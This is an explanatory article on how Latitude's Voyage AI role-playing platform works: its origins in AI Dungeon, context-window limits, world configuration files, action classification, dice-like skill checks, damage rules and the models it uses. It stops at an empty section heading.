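# Voyage: how Latitude's AI role-playing platform works

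## What Voyage is and why Latitude built it

Voyage is a text-based role-playing platform from Latitude, the San Francisco company behind the AI story game AI Dungeon. A player describes a world in ordinary language, or enters one that someone else made, and then types what their character does. Language models write the reply. Separate software, which Latitude calls the World Engine, tracks facts in the game, such as who is hurt, what the player carries, and how the locals feel about the player. Latitude announced Voyage on 21 April 2026, when access was still mostly by invitation, and opened it to the public in August 2026.

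In a role-playing game, or RPG, the player plays a character and makes choices in a world with other characters. Tabletop RPGs, of which Dungeons & Dragons is the best known, rely on a human game master, who describes the world, speaks for the characters the players do not control, and decides what happens when players act. Players can attempt anything because the game master can respond to whatever they try.

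Video-game RPGs such as *Skyrim* replace that person with material that writers prepare in advance. Non-player characters (NPCs), the characters no human player controls, usually talk through dialogue trees, in which the player picks one of a few prepared lines and each line leads to another prepared set. This works well until the player wants to do something no writer foresaw. In Digital Trends' *Voyage is an A.I. gaming paradise where bots write the rules*, Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder and chief executive, gave the example of a player who offers a troll a cupcake instead of fighting it, discovers that they both love pastry, and opens a shop with it in the city.

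A language model can handle the cupcake because it can write a plausible continuation from the opening of a scene and a player's typed action, however odd the action. The model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and Latitude compares it to a sophisticated autocomplete.

### The April announcement

Walton described one of his own sessions on The NFX Podcast's *How AI Is Rewriting Video Games w/ Nick Walton*, whose host is an investor in Latitude. He began as a fugitive from a "void queen" so feared that even the rebels he found would not fight her. In a workshop abandoned for 200 years, a robot named Sentinel Prime tried to kill him. He overrode its defences, and it became a travelling companion that did not know what to do when he hugged it. He played from about eight on a Saturday morning until about nine that night. This is a chief executive's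 anecdote about his own product, but it gives a fair idea of the format, which is long, conversational, and driven by relationships as much as by fights. Friends can also share a world, and according to Latitude's *How do I get Voyage Access?*, people without access could join multiplayer games as guests during the beta.

Latitude made much larger claims in its press release, *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*. It called Voyage the first RPG in which nothing is scripted. It said NPCs remember past dealings across sessions and act on their own motives, so they can hold grudges, switch alliances and pursue goals, and that the game "keeps evolving even after you log off". The World Engine tracks health, inventory, money, geography, relationships and long-term consequences across thousands of turns, each of which is one cycle of player action, resolution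 and narration. Latitude said Voyage followed five years of research and development and six prototype engines.

Press coverage did little to test these claims. GamesBeat reproduced the passage about the World Engine nearly word for word. Outlook Respawn (2026) confirmed the date and added that the platform uses Google's Gemini models.

Latitude already had a popular AI story game, but it spent years on another piece of software because, according to its release, most AI systems "default to agreeable improvisation", whereas the World Engine acts as an impartial game master. This suggests that a language model running a game alone loses track of what has happened and goes along with whatever the player asserts.

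### Why a language model loses track of a long game

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Each time the player acts, the game sends the model a new block of text to continue. The maximum size of this text is called the context window, which developers measure in tokens. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters by the rule of thumb Latitude gives players. Anything that does not fit in the window does not affect the reply.

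LSE's guide *Context Length* gives the example of a model that can take 2,000 words and a user who opens with 500 words of instructions. When the conversation reaches 2,100 words, the model no longer sees the first 100 words of those instructions. The effect may be negligible or severe, depending on what those words were.

AI Dungeon shows how tight the limit can be in a commercial game. The first two columns below come from Latitude's *Memberships & Benefits*. The other two are conversions at four characters per token and 150 tokens per reply, the reply length that Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences* suggests for many models.

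| AI Dungeon membership | Context window, up to | Characters, roughly | Replies that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 27 |
| Journey | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 53 |
| Legend | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 | 107 |
| Mythic and Ultimate | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 213 |

The real number of replies is lower because the story shares the window with the player's actions, standing instructions to the model, a summary, permanent plot notes, and "Story Cards", which are notes about particular people or places that the game inserts when they become relevant. Some models also have less context than the table shows, and free players get only 2,000 tokens with several of them. When space runs out, the game trims the beginning of the story or leaves out some cards.

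Latitude gives the example of a player who entered a room five actions ago. If the context window covers only the last two actions, the model can't tell that the player is in the room. It may have them enter again or place them somewhere else. Adding Story Cards that describe the room doesn't help, because the model has lost the player's location.

Latitude's *All About the Memory System* describes AI Dungeon's partial remedy, software that automatically stores key information from the story and retrieves it later. Free players get 25 memories and Ultimate members get 800. But retrieved memories take up space in the same window, which leaves less room for the recent story.

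Latitude offers context windows of up to 128,000 tokens with some models on its most expensive tiers. One of these models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, can take up to 256,000 tokens according to Dartmouth's *AI Model Comparisons*, but a Journey member gets at most 4,000 as standard. Cost therefore sets the limit that most players run into. Latitude explains that a longer context costs more to compute.

The cost builds up quickly because the model has to process the story again at every turn. In a game of 1,000 replies at 150 tokens each, sending the whole story every time means processing about 75 million tokens, compared with at most 4 million for a 4,000-token window. Caching, which reuses work on text that has not changed, lowers the cost, and Latitude uses it for some models. Even so, a 128,000-token window holds only about 850 replies, and Latitude promised consistency over thousands of turns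 in the April release.

Even an unlimited context window would not solve every problem. If a player has earned, spent, lost and stolen coins over 600 turns, their current total may not appear anywhere in the text, in which case the model has to recalculate it whenever it matters. Better models make fewer mistakes at this, but storing the total removes the need to recalculate it.

Agreeableness is a separate problem, and a longer memory does not fix it. If a player types that they draw an enchanted sword from their pack, that sentence becomes part of the story, and the most natural continuation is for the sword to come out, even if the character never owned one. Latitude has tried to correct this by tuning a family of AI Dungeon models, called Wayfarer, towards combat, injury and harsh consequences. Latitude reports that many paying members use the smaller Wayfarer model, although it is free,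 because it brings stakes and a chance of death. This is indirect evidence that players find other models too kind.

Training is also an imprecise tool. Latitude warns that the current small version, Wayfarer Small 2, may keep introducing conflict even when the player has asked for a gentle story. Making a model harsher also doesn't make it better at enforcing the game's rules, because nothing checks whether the sword is in the player's pack.

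Walton's solution is to keep the facts separate from the prose. On The NFX Podcast, he argued that AI models need a "world engine layer" underneath them. He said the same of Genie, Google's system for generating explorable worlds. In his account, Genie gives the player about 60 seconds before its memory fades, and it has no rules or way to progress. With an engine underneath, he said, a player can leave a place and return a thousand turns later to find it still there.

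Latitude calls the World Engine "deterministic", which generally means that fixed rules always produce the same output from the same inputs. The stored facts make up the world state, and the Narrator is the language model that writes the text a player reads. In this system, the sword is an entry in an inventory that software can look up, and it remains there however long the story grows.

The Narrator is still a language model with a finite context window. The engine has to give it the right facts at every turn, and even then the Narrator may contradict them. Latitude claims in its press release that the AI "can't hallucinate them away", which is more plausible for the stored record than for the story on the screen.

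### From AI Dungeon to Voyage

Walton got the idea through a hackathon in 2019 (in March, as he remembers it), where he tried an early, small version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 that could barely write a coherent sentence. He had recently begun playing Dungeons & Dragons with his family, and he started using a university AI lab to train the model on adventure stories. He couldn't pay for the processors himself, so he released the game as a notebook on Google Colab, which runs people's code on Google's machines. By his account, about 100,000 people played it within a day.

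The forgetting was far worse then. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* lists GPT-2's context window as 1,024 tokens, enough for six or seven replies of the length in the table above. Digital Trends reported that an early version would begin a story about knights fighting dragons, then drift into a review of a fantasy game. Players enjoyed some of this, and Walton told The NFX Podcast that the model's wild inventions were part of the early charm.

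When OpenAI released GPT-3, Latitude quietly switched some players to it, and they noticed immediately. The switch took a one-line change to the code. Latitude could therefore get better prose by adopting another company's newer model, but it would have to build a world with lasting facts itself.

The first product named Voyage was instead a collection of small games that Latitude planned to sell by subscription. *AI Dungeon’s creators are launching an experimental AI-powered game platform* (2021), a December press report, covered its closed beta, for which existing AI Dungeon users could join a waiting list. In *Medieval Problems*, the player was a king who typed solutions to his kingdom's troubles. In *Things*, players combined objects, so that a camera and the internet might make YouTube, and in *Pixel This*, they guessed what an AI was drawing. Latitude also planned to give subscribers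 tools for building AI characters and games without programming.

Walton told Digital Trends at the time that AI Dungeon was "5%" of what the company wanted to build. Latitude still had to work out how to connect what a character says to what is in the game world. Walton gave the hypothetical example of an AI character in *Skyrim* who asks the player to slay a dragon and promises a sword in return, when the game contains neither.

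Latitude called its next attempt Heroes. During these years it was also working to resolve a dispute with players over moderation and privacy in AI Dungeon. *Heroes Early Preview*, updated on 24 October 2023, describes Heroes as the next major update to AI Dungeon, which would turn it into a full RPG with inventory, quests, character levels and skills. Latitude admitted there that many users had assumed AI Dungeon already was one when they first played it. The company recruited testers, whom it called Pioneers, from its online community.

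Heroes probably became Voyage, but Latitude does not say so in its Heroes preview or its guide to Voyage access. The evidence is that Latitude promised largely the same features for Heroes as it later advertised for Voyage, and again gave hand-picked Pioneers access first. The five years of development, counted back from April 2026, also include both Heroes and the 2021 beta, so either could be among the six prototype engines, which Latitude did not name in the release.

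After the Pioneers, Latitude admitted new players in waves from a waiting list, then ran an "Expanded Beta" in which active players received invite codes to hand out. The listing in AppGoblin's *Voyage* indicates that an Android version was in Google's app store by 9 April 2026. Voyage was still partway through testing when Latitude described it as "launched" on 21 April. *AI Dungeon maker Latitude unveils Voyage, a platform for creating AI-powered RPGs* noted that an open beta was planned for later in the year. In that article, Walton said that Voyage solved all the problems AI Dungeon alone could not fully overcome. The open beta followed in August.

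Much of the public detail about how the World Engine works comes from an unofficial community wiki. It documents version 33 of the engine as of June 2026, two months before the public opening, and Latitude may have changed any part of it since. The wiki gives the names of settings and the order in which things happen, which a press release leaves out. Latitude's own documentation is more authoritative where it covers the same point.

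## How a written description becomes a playable world

A creator can start a Voyage world by describing its setting in a few paragraphs, which Latitude's World Generator turns into a playable world. Latitude promises a "ready-to-play world in just a few minutes" in its guide for creators. The world includes both the setting (its genre, look and places) and the rules (what characters can do, how they gain levels and how hard the fights are).

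Latitude says, "If it can be imagined, it can become a game." Suppose a creator describes an 18th-century fishing village facing an alien invasion. The description might cover the village, the empty nets, and the thing on the seabed keeping the fish away. A playable version also needs neighbouring places, villagers, local rivalries, objects, and a way to decide whether a fisherman can row through a storm.

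All of this goes into the world configuration, a text file in JSON, a format that organises information as labels and values. Latitude compares the file to the outline of an essay. The creator can play the generated world as it is, or open the file in Voyage's editor and change any part of it. The creator can then publish the world after an automatic content check.

According to VoyageWiki's *V33 reference*, the community documentation of engine version 33, creators edit most parts of the configuration directly as JSON. The map is easier to edit because creators can use the Map Editor, where clicking an empty square creates a region and clicking inside a region creates a location. Each has a form for its name and description. Every configuration must also include a field called `heroesVersion`, further evidence that Latitude's Heroes project became Voyage.

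### The parts of a world

Places in Voyage fit inside one another at four levels. A realm is a whole world or plane of existence, and most worlds need only one. It contains regions, which are the squares on the player's map. Regions contain locations, such as towns and ruins, and a location can contain areas that the player moves between. The fishing village could be a location called Pennick Cove, in a region called Lizard Coast, with a harbour and a chapel as its areas. Part of its entry might look like this (author's illustration, not from a published world):

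```json
{
  "Pennick Cove": {
    "name": "Pennick Cove",
    "basicInfo": "A Cornish fishing village in the autumn of 1762. The boats have come home empty for nine days.",
    "hiddenInfo": "An alien craft lies on the seabed a mile offshore. Two of its crew have taken the shape of drowned fishermen.",
    "region": "Lizard Coast",
    "x": -12,
    "y": 20,
    "radius": 3,
    "complexityType": "complex",
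    "detailType": "detailed",
    "areas": {
      "Harbour": {
        "description": "A stone quay that smells of tar. The gulls have gone.",
        "paths": ["Chapel"]
      },
      "Chapel": {
        "description": "A whitewashed hall with two new names on the wall.",
        "paths": ["Harbour"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The coordinates put the village 12 units west and 20 units south of the centre of its region, which is 100 units wide by default. The `paths` entries let the player walk between the harbour and the chapel. Small mistakes in the labels can cause problems without any warning. For example, if the creator labelled the harbour's text `basicInfo`, as in the village's entry, the harbour would appear in the game with no description.

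Factions are organisations whose members share a goal. Pennick Cove might have customs officers, whose authority covers the whole coast, and a small smuggling ring. World lore holds facts that don't belong to a single place or person, such as what the villagers do with a drowned man's boat. VoyageWiki calls such traditions too rare and especially useful, because the language model can apply them when a relevant situation comes up.

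Items are the objects that characters carry and use. The creator has to define only the ones characters might start with, because language models generate others during play, according to VoyageWiki's *World*.

Four more parts determine what a player's character can do. Attributes are basic qualities such as strength. Skills, such as seamanship, cover the things a character attempts, and each draws on one attribute. Traits are choices the player makes when creating a character, such as a background or profession, and can grant skills, items and abilities. Abilities are named techniques. In Pennick Cove, a player who picks the Smuggler trait might start with a dark lantern and a bonus to stealth, then learn an ability called Read the Tide when their seamanship reaches level 10.

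The engine enforces only some of what a creator writes. It calculates an ability's numerical bonus and how long the player must wait before using it again. If the description adds that the ability calms a storm, the Narrator has to read that and apply it. The configuration also has fields for ruling out combinations of traits, but they don't work yet. To stop a player from being both a smuggler and a customs officer, the creator has to put the two traits in one category and allow only one choice from it.

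Finally, the world needs at least one story start, an opening scenario that the player selects. According to VoyageWiki's *Story Starts*, the engine then chooses a starting location and area, adds any companions, assigns the starting items and sets the calendar to day 1. A language model then writes the opening scene from the creator's notes.

### What players never read

Locations, factions and NPCs each have two descriptions. `basicInfo` contains what people in the world can see or commonly know, and `hiddenInfo` contains what the player has yet to discover. The language model receives both, so the Narrator can hint at the craft off Pennick Cove from the first turn, perhaps with a glow under the water, before anyone finds it. Regions also have a `hiddenInfo` field, but VoyageWiki's contributors know of no function for it and recommend leaving it empty.

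Players never read the world lore directly. Traits have a `description`, which the player sees when choosing, and a `quirk`, which instructs the Narrator. The Smuggler's description might mention danger and French brandy, while its quirk makes customs officers suspicious of the character. Players directly read only a short blurb from a story start, shown on the selection screen.

A creator can also mark a faction as unknown. The Narrator may then describe its members but should not name the faction. The engine counts the faction as discovered only when its exact full name appears in the story, so the contributors recommend revealing it with a trigger, a rule that produces set effects when its conditions are met.

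Apart from such rules, secrecy depends on the language model, which sometimes reveals what it should withhold. For example, NPCs may greet the player by name before any introduction, because the model can see the character sheet. The suggested fix is another written instruction, but the contributors warn that models usually follow these, not always. Players can also question the Narrator in a separate chat, where one of its tools retrieves an NPC's hidden information, so some questions might produce spoilers.

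### How size limits shape the writing

Voyage limits most parts of the configuration by number of characters. These are the main limits in VoyageWiki:

| Part | Whole section | Single text or entry |
|---|---|---|
| World background | 5,000 characters | – |
| World lore | 500,000 characters | 4,000 characters |
| Regions | 500,000 characters | 4,000 per description |
| Locations | 1,000,000 characters | 4,000 per description |
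| NPCs | 1,000,000 characters | 8,000 per NPC |
| Factions | 100,000 characters | 4,000 per description |
| Items | 100,000 characters | 4,000 per description |
| Abilities | 1,000 entries | 2,000 per description |
| Story starts | 100 entries | 4,000 per start |
| Instructions to the models | 20,000 characters per task | 5,000 per instruction |

The four largest sections can hold 3 million characters between them, or about 750,000 tokens at four characters per token. That is nearly six times the largest context window in AI Dungeon, so the engine has to select which text to give the model.

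The model receives the world background, a summary of the setting, every time. It receives world lore through semantic search, which finds entries close in meaning to the current scene. For Pennick Cove, the year and the state of the war with France belong in the background, because a mistake about either could spoil any scene. The law on salvaging wrecks can go in the lore, because it matters only once the player finds a wreck.

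Every lore entry competes for selection in every scene, wherever the player is. The contributors therefore expect 50 to 100 focused entries to work better than 300 broad ones, and suggest 500 to 800 characters for most topics. At most, that would use 80,000 of the 500,000 characters available. If they are right, adding lore stops helping well before the official limit, but they give no test results to support these numbers.

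They also recommend giving every faction a lore entry with the same text as its public description. The engine can then find the faction either by name or by meaning. The duplicate text takes up extra space, but two different versions could lead the Narrator to contradict itself.

### Mods and remixes

A mod is a partial world that creators can add to other worlds. The creator makes it in the same editor used for full worlds, fills in only the sections they want, and publishes it under a short ID. Latitude says players can also combine several mods to make a new world. A mod for Pennick Cove might contain only salvaged alien devices. VoyageWiki's examples include mods that replace names such as Marcus and Elena, or delete the phrase "with practiced efficiency" whenever a model writes it.

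When a creator applies a mod, the engine merges it into the world, adding new items and locations to the existing ones. If the world and a mod both have a replacement for the same name, the engine uses the world's version. If two mods conflict, it uses the one higher in the list. The contributors tested how items merge and relied on an official description for locations, but they have not tested most other sections.

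The combined world still has to fit within the size limits. If it doesn't, the creator gets the message "Failed to build mods", which doesn't identify the limit exceeded or the mod responsible. The only way to find that mod is to remove mods one at a time.

Players can also make an editable copy of a published world, called a remix. The engine treats the remix as a layer above all the mods, so its entries override conflicting entries from the mods. Many users report that content sometimes disappears after merging, most often in remixed worlds with mods added. The contributors suggest copying the remix's full JSON into a new world and adding the mods there.

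### Tools that write or edit configurations

People have built their own tools for this work. *The World Puppeteer* is a customised setup for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent interviews the creator about the world they want, then passes the writing to 20 sub-agents, each of which handles one type of content, such as locations, items or factions. Several sub-agents can work at once. Scripts catch malformed JSON before the parts are combined into a single configuration file.

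Its author publishes it from a GitHub account called nikolaj-lat. The "lat" could be short for Latitude, but the project's page doesn't list an employer, so it is unclear whether the author works there.

Voyage Forge is a visual editor for people who do not want to edit JSON, and it checks their entries as they work. VoyageWiki's *Voyage Heroes* describes it as community-built and does not mention any AI writing features. VoyageWiki also runs a service that lets AI agents look up the rules for each section and check a finished configuration.

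### How much of a world is AI-generated

A world can be almost entirely AI-generated and still be largely fixed before play begins. The World Generator or the World Puppeteer might write every place and faction in Pennick Cove, but those entries exist before the player arrives. This complicates Latitude's claim that nothing in Voyage is scripted. GamesBeat repeated the claim about quests, but the configuration has a section for quests that creators write in advance.

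Language models add a lot of new material during play. If the creator leaves out the village's areas and secrets and sets `detailType` to `basic`, a model writes them when the player first visits, based on the public description. If the player sails past the edge of the prepared map, a model can create a new region with its own locations and factions. Models can also add villagers, quests and skills. The creator can switch off new regions, new skills and random encounters to keep the game closer to what they wrote.

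How items work is less clear. VoyageWiki says that models generate all items during play, but also that an item the creator has defined may appear in the story. In practice, the creator can't count on a player finding a particular object unless a character starts with it.

The creator's writing also influences the improvised material. When a model fills in a location, the engine supplies a theme chosen at random from the configuration. One example in the wiki is a place where somebody holds power that nobody else can openly challenge. If the creator has deleted all the themes, the engine crashes when it tries to choose one.

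Latitude treats the quick version as a starting point. Its guide has one how-to article on the World Generator and 15 on customising the result. Latitude tells creators who want a "truly great world" to expect to spend plenty of time adding detail, getting feedback from players and revising, but doesn't estimate how many hours this takes.

Under the wiki's recommendations, a world with six regions has at least 18 locations, three in each region. If half of them have four areas, the creator needs 36 area descriptions of 200 to 400 characters each, before writing any story characters, lore or quests. A model can draft these quickly, but somebody still has to test whether the world plays well.

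Some faults show up only in play. If the creator describes the aliens' landing in the past tense, the game may open after the landing. VoyageWiki also warns that, without further instructions, the model tends to begin every game with the same prominent NPC in the same place, whatever character the player has made. Creators would miss this repetition if they tried each story start only once.

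## What happens when a player types an action

When a player types an action, the engine has to establish what kind of action it is, whether it succeeds and what it changes. VoyageWiki's *Triggers* gives most of the sequence for version 33, and the wiki's pages on skills and combat supply the rest:

1. The player describes an action in their own words.
2. A lightweight AI classifier assigns it an intent, such as attack or travel.
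3. In the planning phase, the engine checks any triggers that depend on what the player just did.
4. The engine resolves the action as a success, a partial success or a failure.
5. The Narrator writes a scene in which that result happens.
6. In the state phase, the engine checks the remaining triggers, and language models update the records of people and possessions.

The contributors place steps 3 and 4 before the narration but don't say which of the two comes first. They describe a turn as two AI calls, one for the classifier and one for the Narrator. But the wiki lists separate model tasks for resolving actions, choosing what NPCs do, and updating NPCs and inventories, so an eventful turn probably takes more than two calls. Each call adds to the cost of running the game.

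A trigger's phase affects how quickly the story responds. Suppose Pennick Cove's creator wants the drowned fishermen to look up whenever somebody rings the chapel bell. This trigger depends on the player's action, so the engine checks it before the Narrator starts writing, and the men can look up in the same turn. If the creator wants them to close in when the player's health drops below 20, the engine checks after the scene is finished, and the Narrator receives the instruction one turn later.

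### How the engine classifies an action

The classifier has 17 intents to choose from:

| Intent | Kind of action |
|---|---|
| `attack` | Attacking to do damage |
| `mockAttack` | Sparring or firing a warning shot |
| `subdue` | Capturing someone without hurting them |
| `preventAttack` | Stopping someone else's attack, for example with a distraction |
| `evade` | Dodging, hiding or taking cover |
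| `defend` | Protecting oneself or others |
| `heal` | Healing oneself or an ally |
| `buff` | Making oneself or an ally stronger |
| `interactNPC` | A substantial exchange with a particular character, beyond a greeting |
| `readDocument` | Reading a specific book or document |
| `move` | Going to another area of the same location |
| `travel` | Leaving for a distant location |
| `fastTravel` | Using the fast-travel menu |
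| `teleport` | Relocating instantly, for example by magic |
| `sleep` | Trying to sleep |
| `acceptQuest` | Accepting a quest, through a prompt on the screen after the turn |
| `other` | Everything else, including ordinary talk, gestures and waiting |

Eight of the 17 categories concern fighting or protecting people. Persuasion has no category of its own, so an attempt to talk a customs officer out of searching a boat would probably count as `interactNPC`.

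The classifier treats an action as movement only if the character leaves for another place. If the player types "I need to get to Truro", the character stays where they are, because this is only talk about travelling. "I set off for Truro" should count as `travel`, and "I walk up to the chapel" as `move`. Stepping back from the edge of the quay is neither, because the character remains in the harbour.

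The contributors report that this caution is deliberate. It makes sense because players often discuss plans, and a game that moved them at each mention of a town would be unplayable. The risk is that the classifier misses a real departure. The Narrator might then describe the road to Truro while the stored record still has the character in Pennick Cove.

Once the engine has the right intent, movement is more mechanical. `move` follows the paths the creator drew between areas. `travel` uses map coordinates, so distance and travel time matter. `teleport` and `fastTravel` ignore both.

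### How the engine decides whether an action works

The engine adds up a score for the action and compares it with a target. VoyageWiki gives this formula, here in plain words:

```text
score = random card
      + skill level × skill multiplier
      + (attribute − 10) × attribute multiplier
      + bonus for the type of skill
      + 10 if the game is under 50 turns old
      + modifiers for the circumstances
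```

The random part works like a small pack of cards. At medium difficulty the pack contains −40, −20, −10, 0, 10, 20, 20 and 40. The engine draws one card for each check and puts none back until the pack is empty. A player can therefore get −40 at most twice in a row, at the end of one pack and the start of the next. The average card is 2.5, which slightly favours the player.

Suppose that on turn 30, a smuggler meets one of the false fishermen on the quay at night, and the player types, "I drive the boathook into his chest." The classifier should label this action `attack`. The multipliers below come from VoyageWiki's sample settings, and the other numbers are hypothetical.

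| Part of the score | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with a boathook, level 20 | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| Strength of 14 | (14 − 10) × 2.5 | 10 |
| Type of skill | – | 0 |
| Early-game bonus | – | 10 |
| Darkness and wet stone | – | −10 |
| **Score before the card** | | **30** |

If the target is 35, the player needs a card worth at least 5. Four of the eight cards are high enough, so a full pack gives a 50% chance. From turn 50 the early-game bonus disappears, and only three cards are high enough.

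The player's difficulty setting changes the pack. Easier settings add positive cards and harder ones add negative cards:

| Difficulty | Cards in the pack | Average card | Chance of reaching 35 in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 12 | 9.2 | 67% |
| Easy | 11 | 5.9 | 64% |
| Medium | 8 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Hard | 11 | −2.3 | 36% |
| Very hard | 12 | −5.8 | 33% |

According to another part of the wiki, difficulty changes the number a player has to reach. If the engine does both, the settings differ more than the table shows.

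Suppose the smuggler draws a 20 and finishes on 50, which is 15 above the target. The engine uses this gap to tell a critical success from an ordinary or partial one, but VoyageWiki does not give the boundaries or any standard targets. In its sample skill descriptions, a basic attack needs 10, a powerful strike 20 and an exceptional feat of strength 30, but creators write their own descriptions.

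A world also caps how much any one skill, attribute, ability, card or circumstance can contribute. With a cap of 25, a level-60 skill would add only 25 points. The contributors give 25 as the engine's default in one place and 999 as a "balanced default" in another. They report that most creators use 80 to 100.

Another problem is that ability bonuses can make failure impossible. The contributors suggest giving each ability a bonus equal to the skill level at which it unlocks. They also document that the engine multiplies every such bonus, with a balanced default multiplier of 10. An attack ability that unlocks at level 10 would therefore add 100 points. With that bonus, the smuggler in the example would score at least 90 and could never miss a target of 35. Creators who follow both recommendations should check whether their players ever fail.

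Skills improve with successful use. In the sample settings, a common combat skill earns 40 experience points for each success, so the smuggler would need about 22 more successful attacks to reach level 21. If the creator allows it, characters can also learn a new skill by attempting it.

The Narrator receives the result and determines how it happens. If an attack fails, the false fisherman might step aside, or the boathook might scrape against something hard under his coat. According to VoyageWiki, the Narrator bases this on the NPC's personality, the tone of the world and how badly the player failed. The smuggler might lose their footing after a near miss, while a terrible failure might bring the customs officers running.

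### Damage, health and death

VoyageWiki documents many adjustments to damage, but not the base damage of an attack or how much a better result adds. These are the main adjustments:

- Each point of damage on a weapon adds 10%.
- Each point of armour removes 0.1%, up to a maximum of 90%.
- A defender with a higher level than the attacker takes less damage: 5% less for one level, 9.5% for two, and at most 27.5% for ten or more.
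- A vulnerability to the type of damage adds 50%, a resistance halves the damage, and an immunity removes it all.
- A hidden random step removes up to 40 points from each hit.

Suppose the boathook would do 60 damage before any reductions. The smuggler is level 1, and the false fisherman is level 3 with 50 points of armour. If the engine applies the reductions one after another, armour takes off 3 points and the difference in level about 5, leaving 52. The step hidden from the player can then leave anywhere from 12 to 52 damage, so it can matter far more than the armour.

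An NPC's health depends on its level and its tier, a label for how formidable the creator wants it to be. With the sample settings, the formula is (12 × level + 66) × the tier's multiplier. An average NPC at level 3 has 102 health, so the false fisherman could survive one to eight such hits.

| Tier | Health multiplier | Health at level 3, roughly | Damage multiplier | At zero health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
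| Trivial | 0.15 | 15 | 0.65 | Dies at once |
| Weak | 0.5 | 51 | 0.8 | Dies at once |
| Average | 1 | 102 | 1 | Dies at once |
| Strong | 1.25 | 128 | 1.12 | Dies at once |
| Elite | 1.5 | 153 | 1.25 | Three-turn countdown |
| Boss | 1.7 | 173 | 1.35 | Three-turn countdown |
| Mythic | 1.85 | 189 | 1.55 | Three-turn countdown |

Level can matter more than tier. An average guard at level 13 has 222 health, more than a mythic creature at level 3, even though the contributors reserve the mythic tier for threats to the whole world. If a creator sets an important villain's tier but forgets the level, the engine picks level 1 or 2 at random, so the villain may be weak.

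During the countdown, an NPC goes from near death to dying to permanently dead. Other characters can still save it in the first turn. The player's companions get the same countdown whatever their tier.

Player characters follow different rules. In the sample settings, they start with 80 health and gain 10 per level, plus an extra 5 at every fifth level, reaching 290 at level 20. The creator uses a setting called `permadeath` to choose whether death at zero health is permanent, and writes an instruction for the Narrator on how the defeat should play out. In Pennick Cove, the tide might carry a beaten smuggler to the customs house, where they wake without their brandy. VoyageWiki's contributors do not know exactly when the engine applies this instruction.

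Health is one of several resources, which appear as bars on the screen. Creators can add others, such as stamina or magical energy. The engine stores each bar's value, restores a fixed amount every turn and refills some or all of the bar when the character rests. For many actions, a language model determines how much to deduct, guided by the creator's notes. Without clear notes, it deducts inconsistent amounts. The contributors also recommend listing cases where nothing should change, because the model may otherwise reduce health when the story mentions that an old wound aches.

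The engine doesn't keep a turn order in combat or count how many turns a poison lasts. The Narrator improvises both unless the creator writes a script to track them.

Creators can also offer game modes, which players choose when they make a character and can change later. A mode is mainly a set of instructions to the Narrator, for example to make food scarce or to treat the invasion as a comedy. It can also suggest a difficulty level, which the player can override.

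### Which models Voyage uses

Voyage combines Latitude's own models with Google's Gemini Flash for images and Gemma for text and audio, according to *AI Dungeon maker Latitude unveils Voyage, a platform for creating AI-powered RPGs*. Gemma is Google's family of models with downloadable weights, and Gemini is its main commercial family. Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) instead credits Gemini with the storytelling, characters and progression.

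Google also connects Gemini with the game's logic. Google Cloud's *Building the future of 3D worlds and interactive play with Gemini*, an announcement of a talk by Latitude, mentions the Gemini 3 family and Vertex AI, Google's service for running models. These accounts could all be correct, since a small model might classify actions while a larger one writes the story, but they don't establish which model does which job.

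A creator can give an NPC a voice tag such as "male baritone warm", and the model that writes the story selects the tag to use when the character speaks. For portraits, the image model can use a visual description that the Narrator never receives. If a creator mentions a fisherman's scar only in that description, the scar may appear in the fisherman's portrait, but the Narrator won't have that detail.

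### Is the engine deterministic?

Latitude calls the engine's handling of the world state, characters' memory and the rules "deterministic". If that means the same inputs always give the same output, the random cards and the hidden damage step contradict it, unless Latitude counts the order of the cards as an input.

A more generous reading is that fixed rules, applied by code, determine what happens. This is true of a good deal of the engine, but models supply many of the facts to which the rules apply. VoyageWiki's account suggests roughly this division:

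| Part of the turn | What code does | What a model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Runs the action through the engine's rules | Which intent fits |
| Movement | Updates the stored position | Whether the player is really leaving, and for where |
| Skill check | Draws the card, adds up the score and compares it with the target | Which attribute is relevant and, it appears, how hard the task is |
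| Damage | Applies armour, levels and resistances | Whether the story shows that an NPC suffered an injury |
| Resources | Stores and restores each bar | What many actions cost |
| Inventory | Stacks items and applies their bonuses | Whether an item has changed hands |
| Triggers | Checks stored facts and applies effects | Whether a condition in plain language is true |

The model's judgements can matter more than the arithmetic. In the boathook example, a target of 35 gives the smuggler a 50% chance. If the model rates the attack as harder and the target rises to 55, only one card in eight is high enough and the chance falls to 12.5%, even though the engine adds up the score correctly in both cases.

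Updates to the record also depend on the story. VoyageWiki's contributors recommend telling the updating model to record damage to an NPC only when the recent story shows a cause, such as a blow, a fall or a burn. They consider this kind of rule the best defence against invented changes. But the model then relies on the Narrator's prose as evidence. If the boathook misses and the Narrator describes the miss ambiguously, the model could read it as a hit and reduce the fisherman's health.

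The contributors' sample instructions conflict with the combat rules on when an average NPC dies. Under the rules, it dies as soon as its health reaches zero, but under the instructions it is only unconscious or badly wounded until the story confirms its death. The wiki doesn't explain which takes priority.

Inventory tracking has the same weakness. The contributors say that without detailed instructions, the engine adds items to a player's inventory when the player is only browsing in a shop, and completes purchases before the player agrees to the price. A stored inventory keeps the Narrator from losing track of items the player owns, but a model can still add the wrong items to it.

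Players can also ask the Narrator for changes directly in the separate chat, where it has tools to add items, restore health, raise a character's level and move the party. These tools are useful for correcting mistakes, but they may also let a player get an enchanted sword by asking for one, which fits poorly with Latitude's description of the engine as an "impartial Game Master".

Walton's wording is more modest than Latitude's claim about the engine as a whole. He spoke of a world with "deterministic systems", which could mean that some parts follow fixed rules. That fits the wiki's account much better than Latitude's claim does. It also fits Google's statement that Latitude uses Gemini's reasoning to "orchestrate complex game logic", since a fully deterministic engine would not need a language model's reasoning for that.

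VoyageWiki calls triggers deterministic, unlike written instructions to the Narrator. The distinction is useful to creators but does not always hold, because a model judges some trigger conditions, and the engine evaluates only the most relevant of these each turn. A trigger's effect may also be just another instruction to the Narrator.

### When travel leads to the wrong realm

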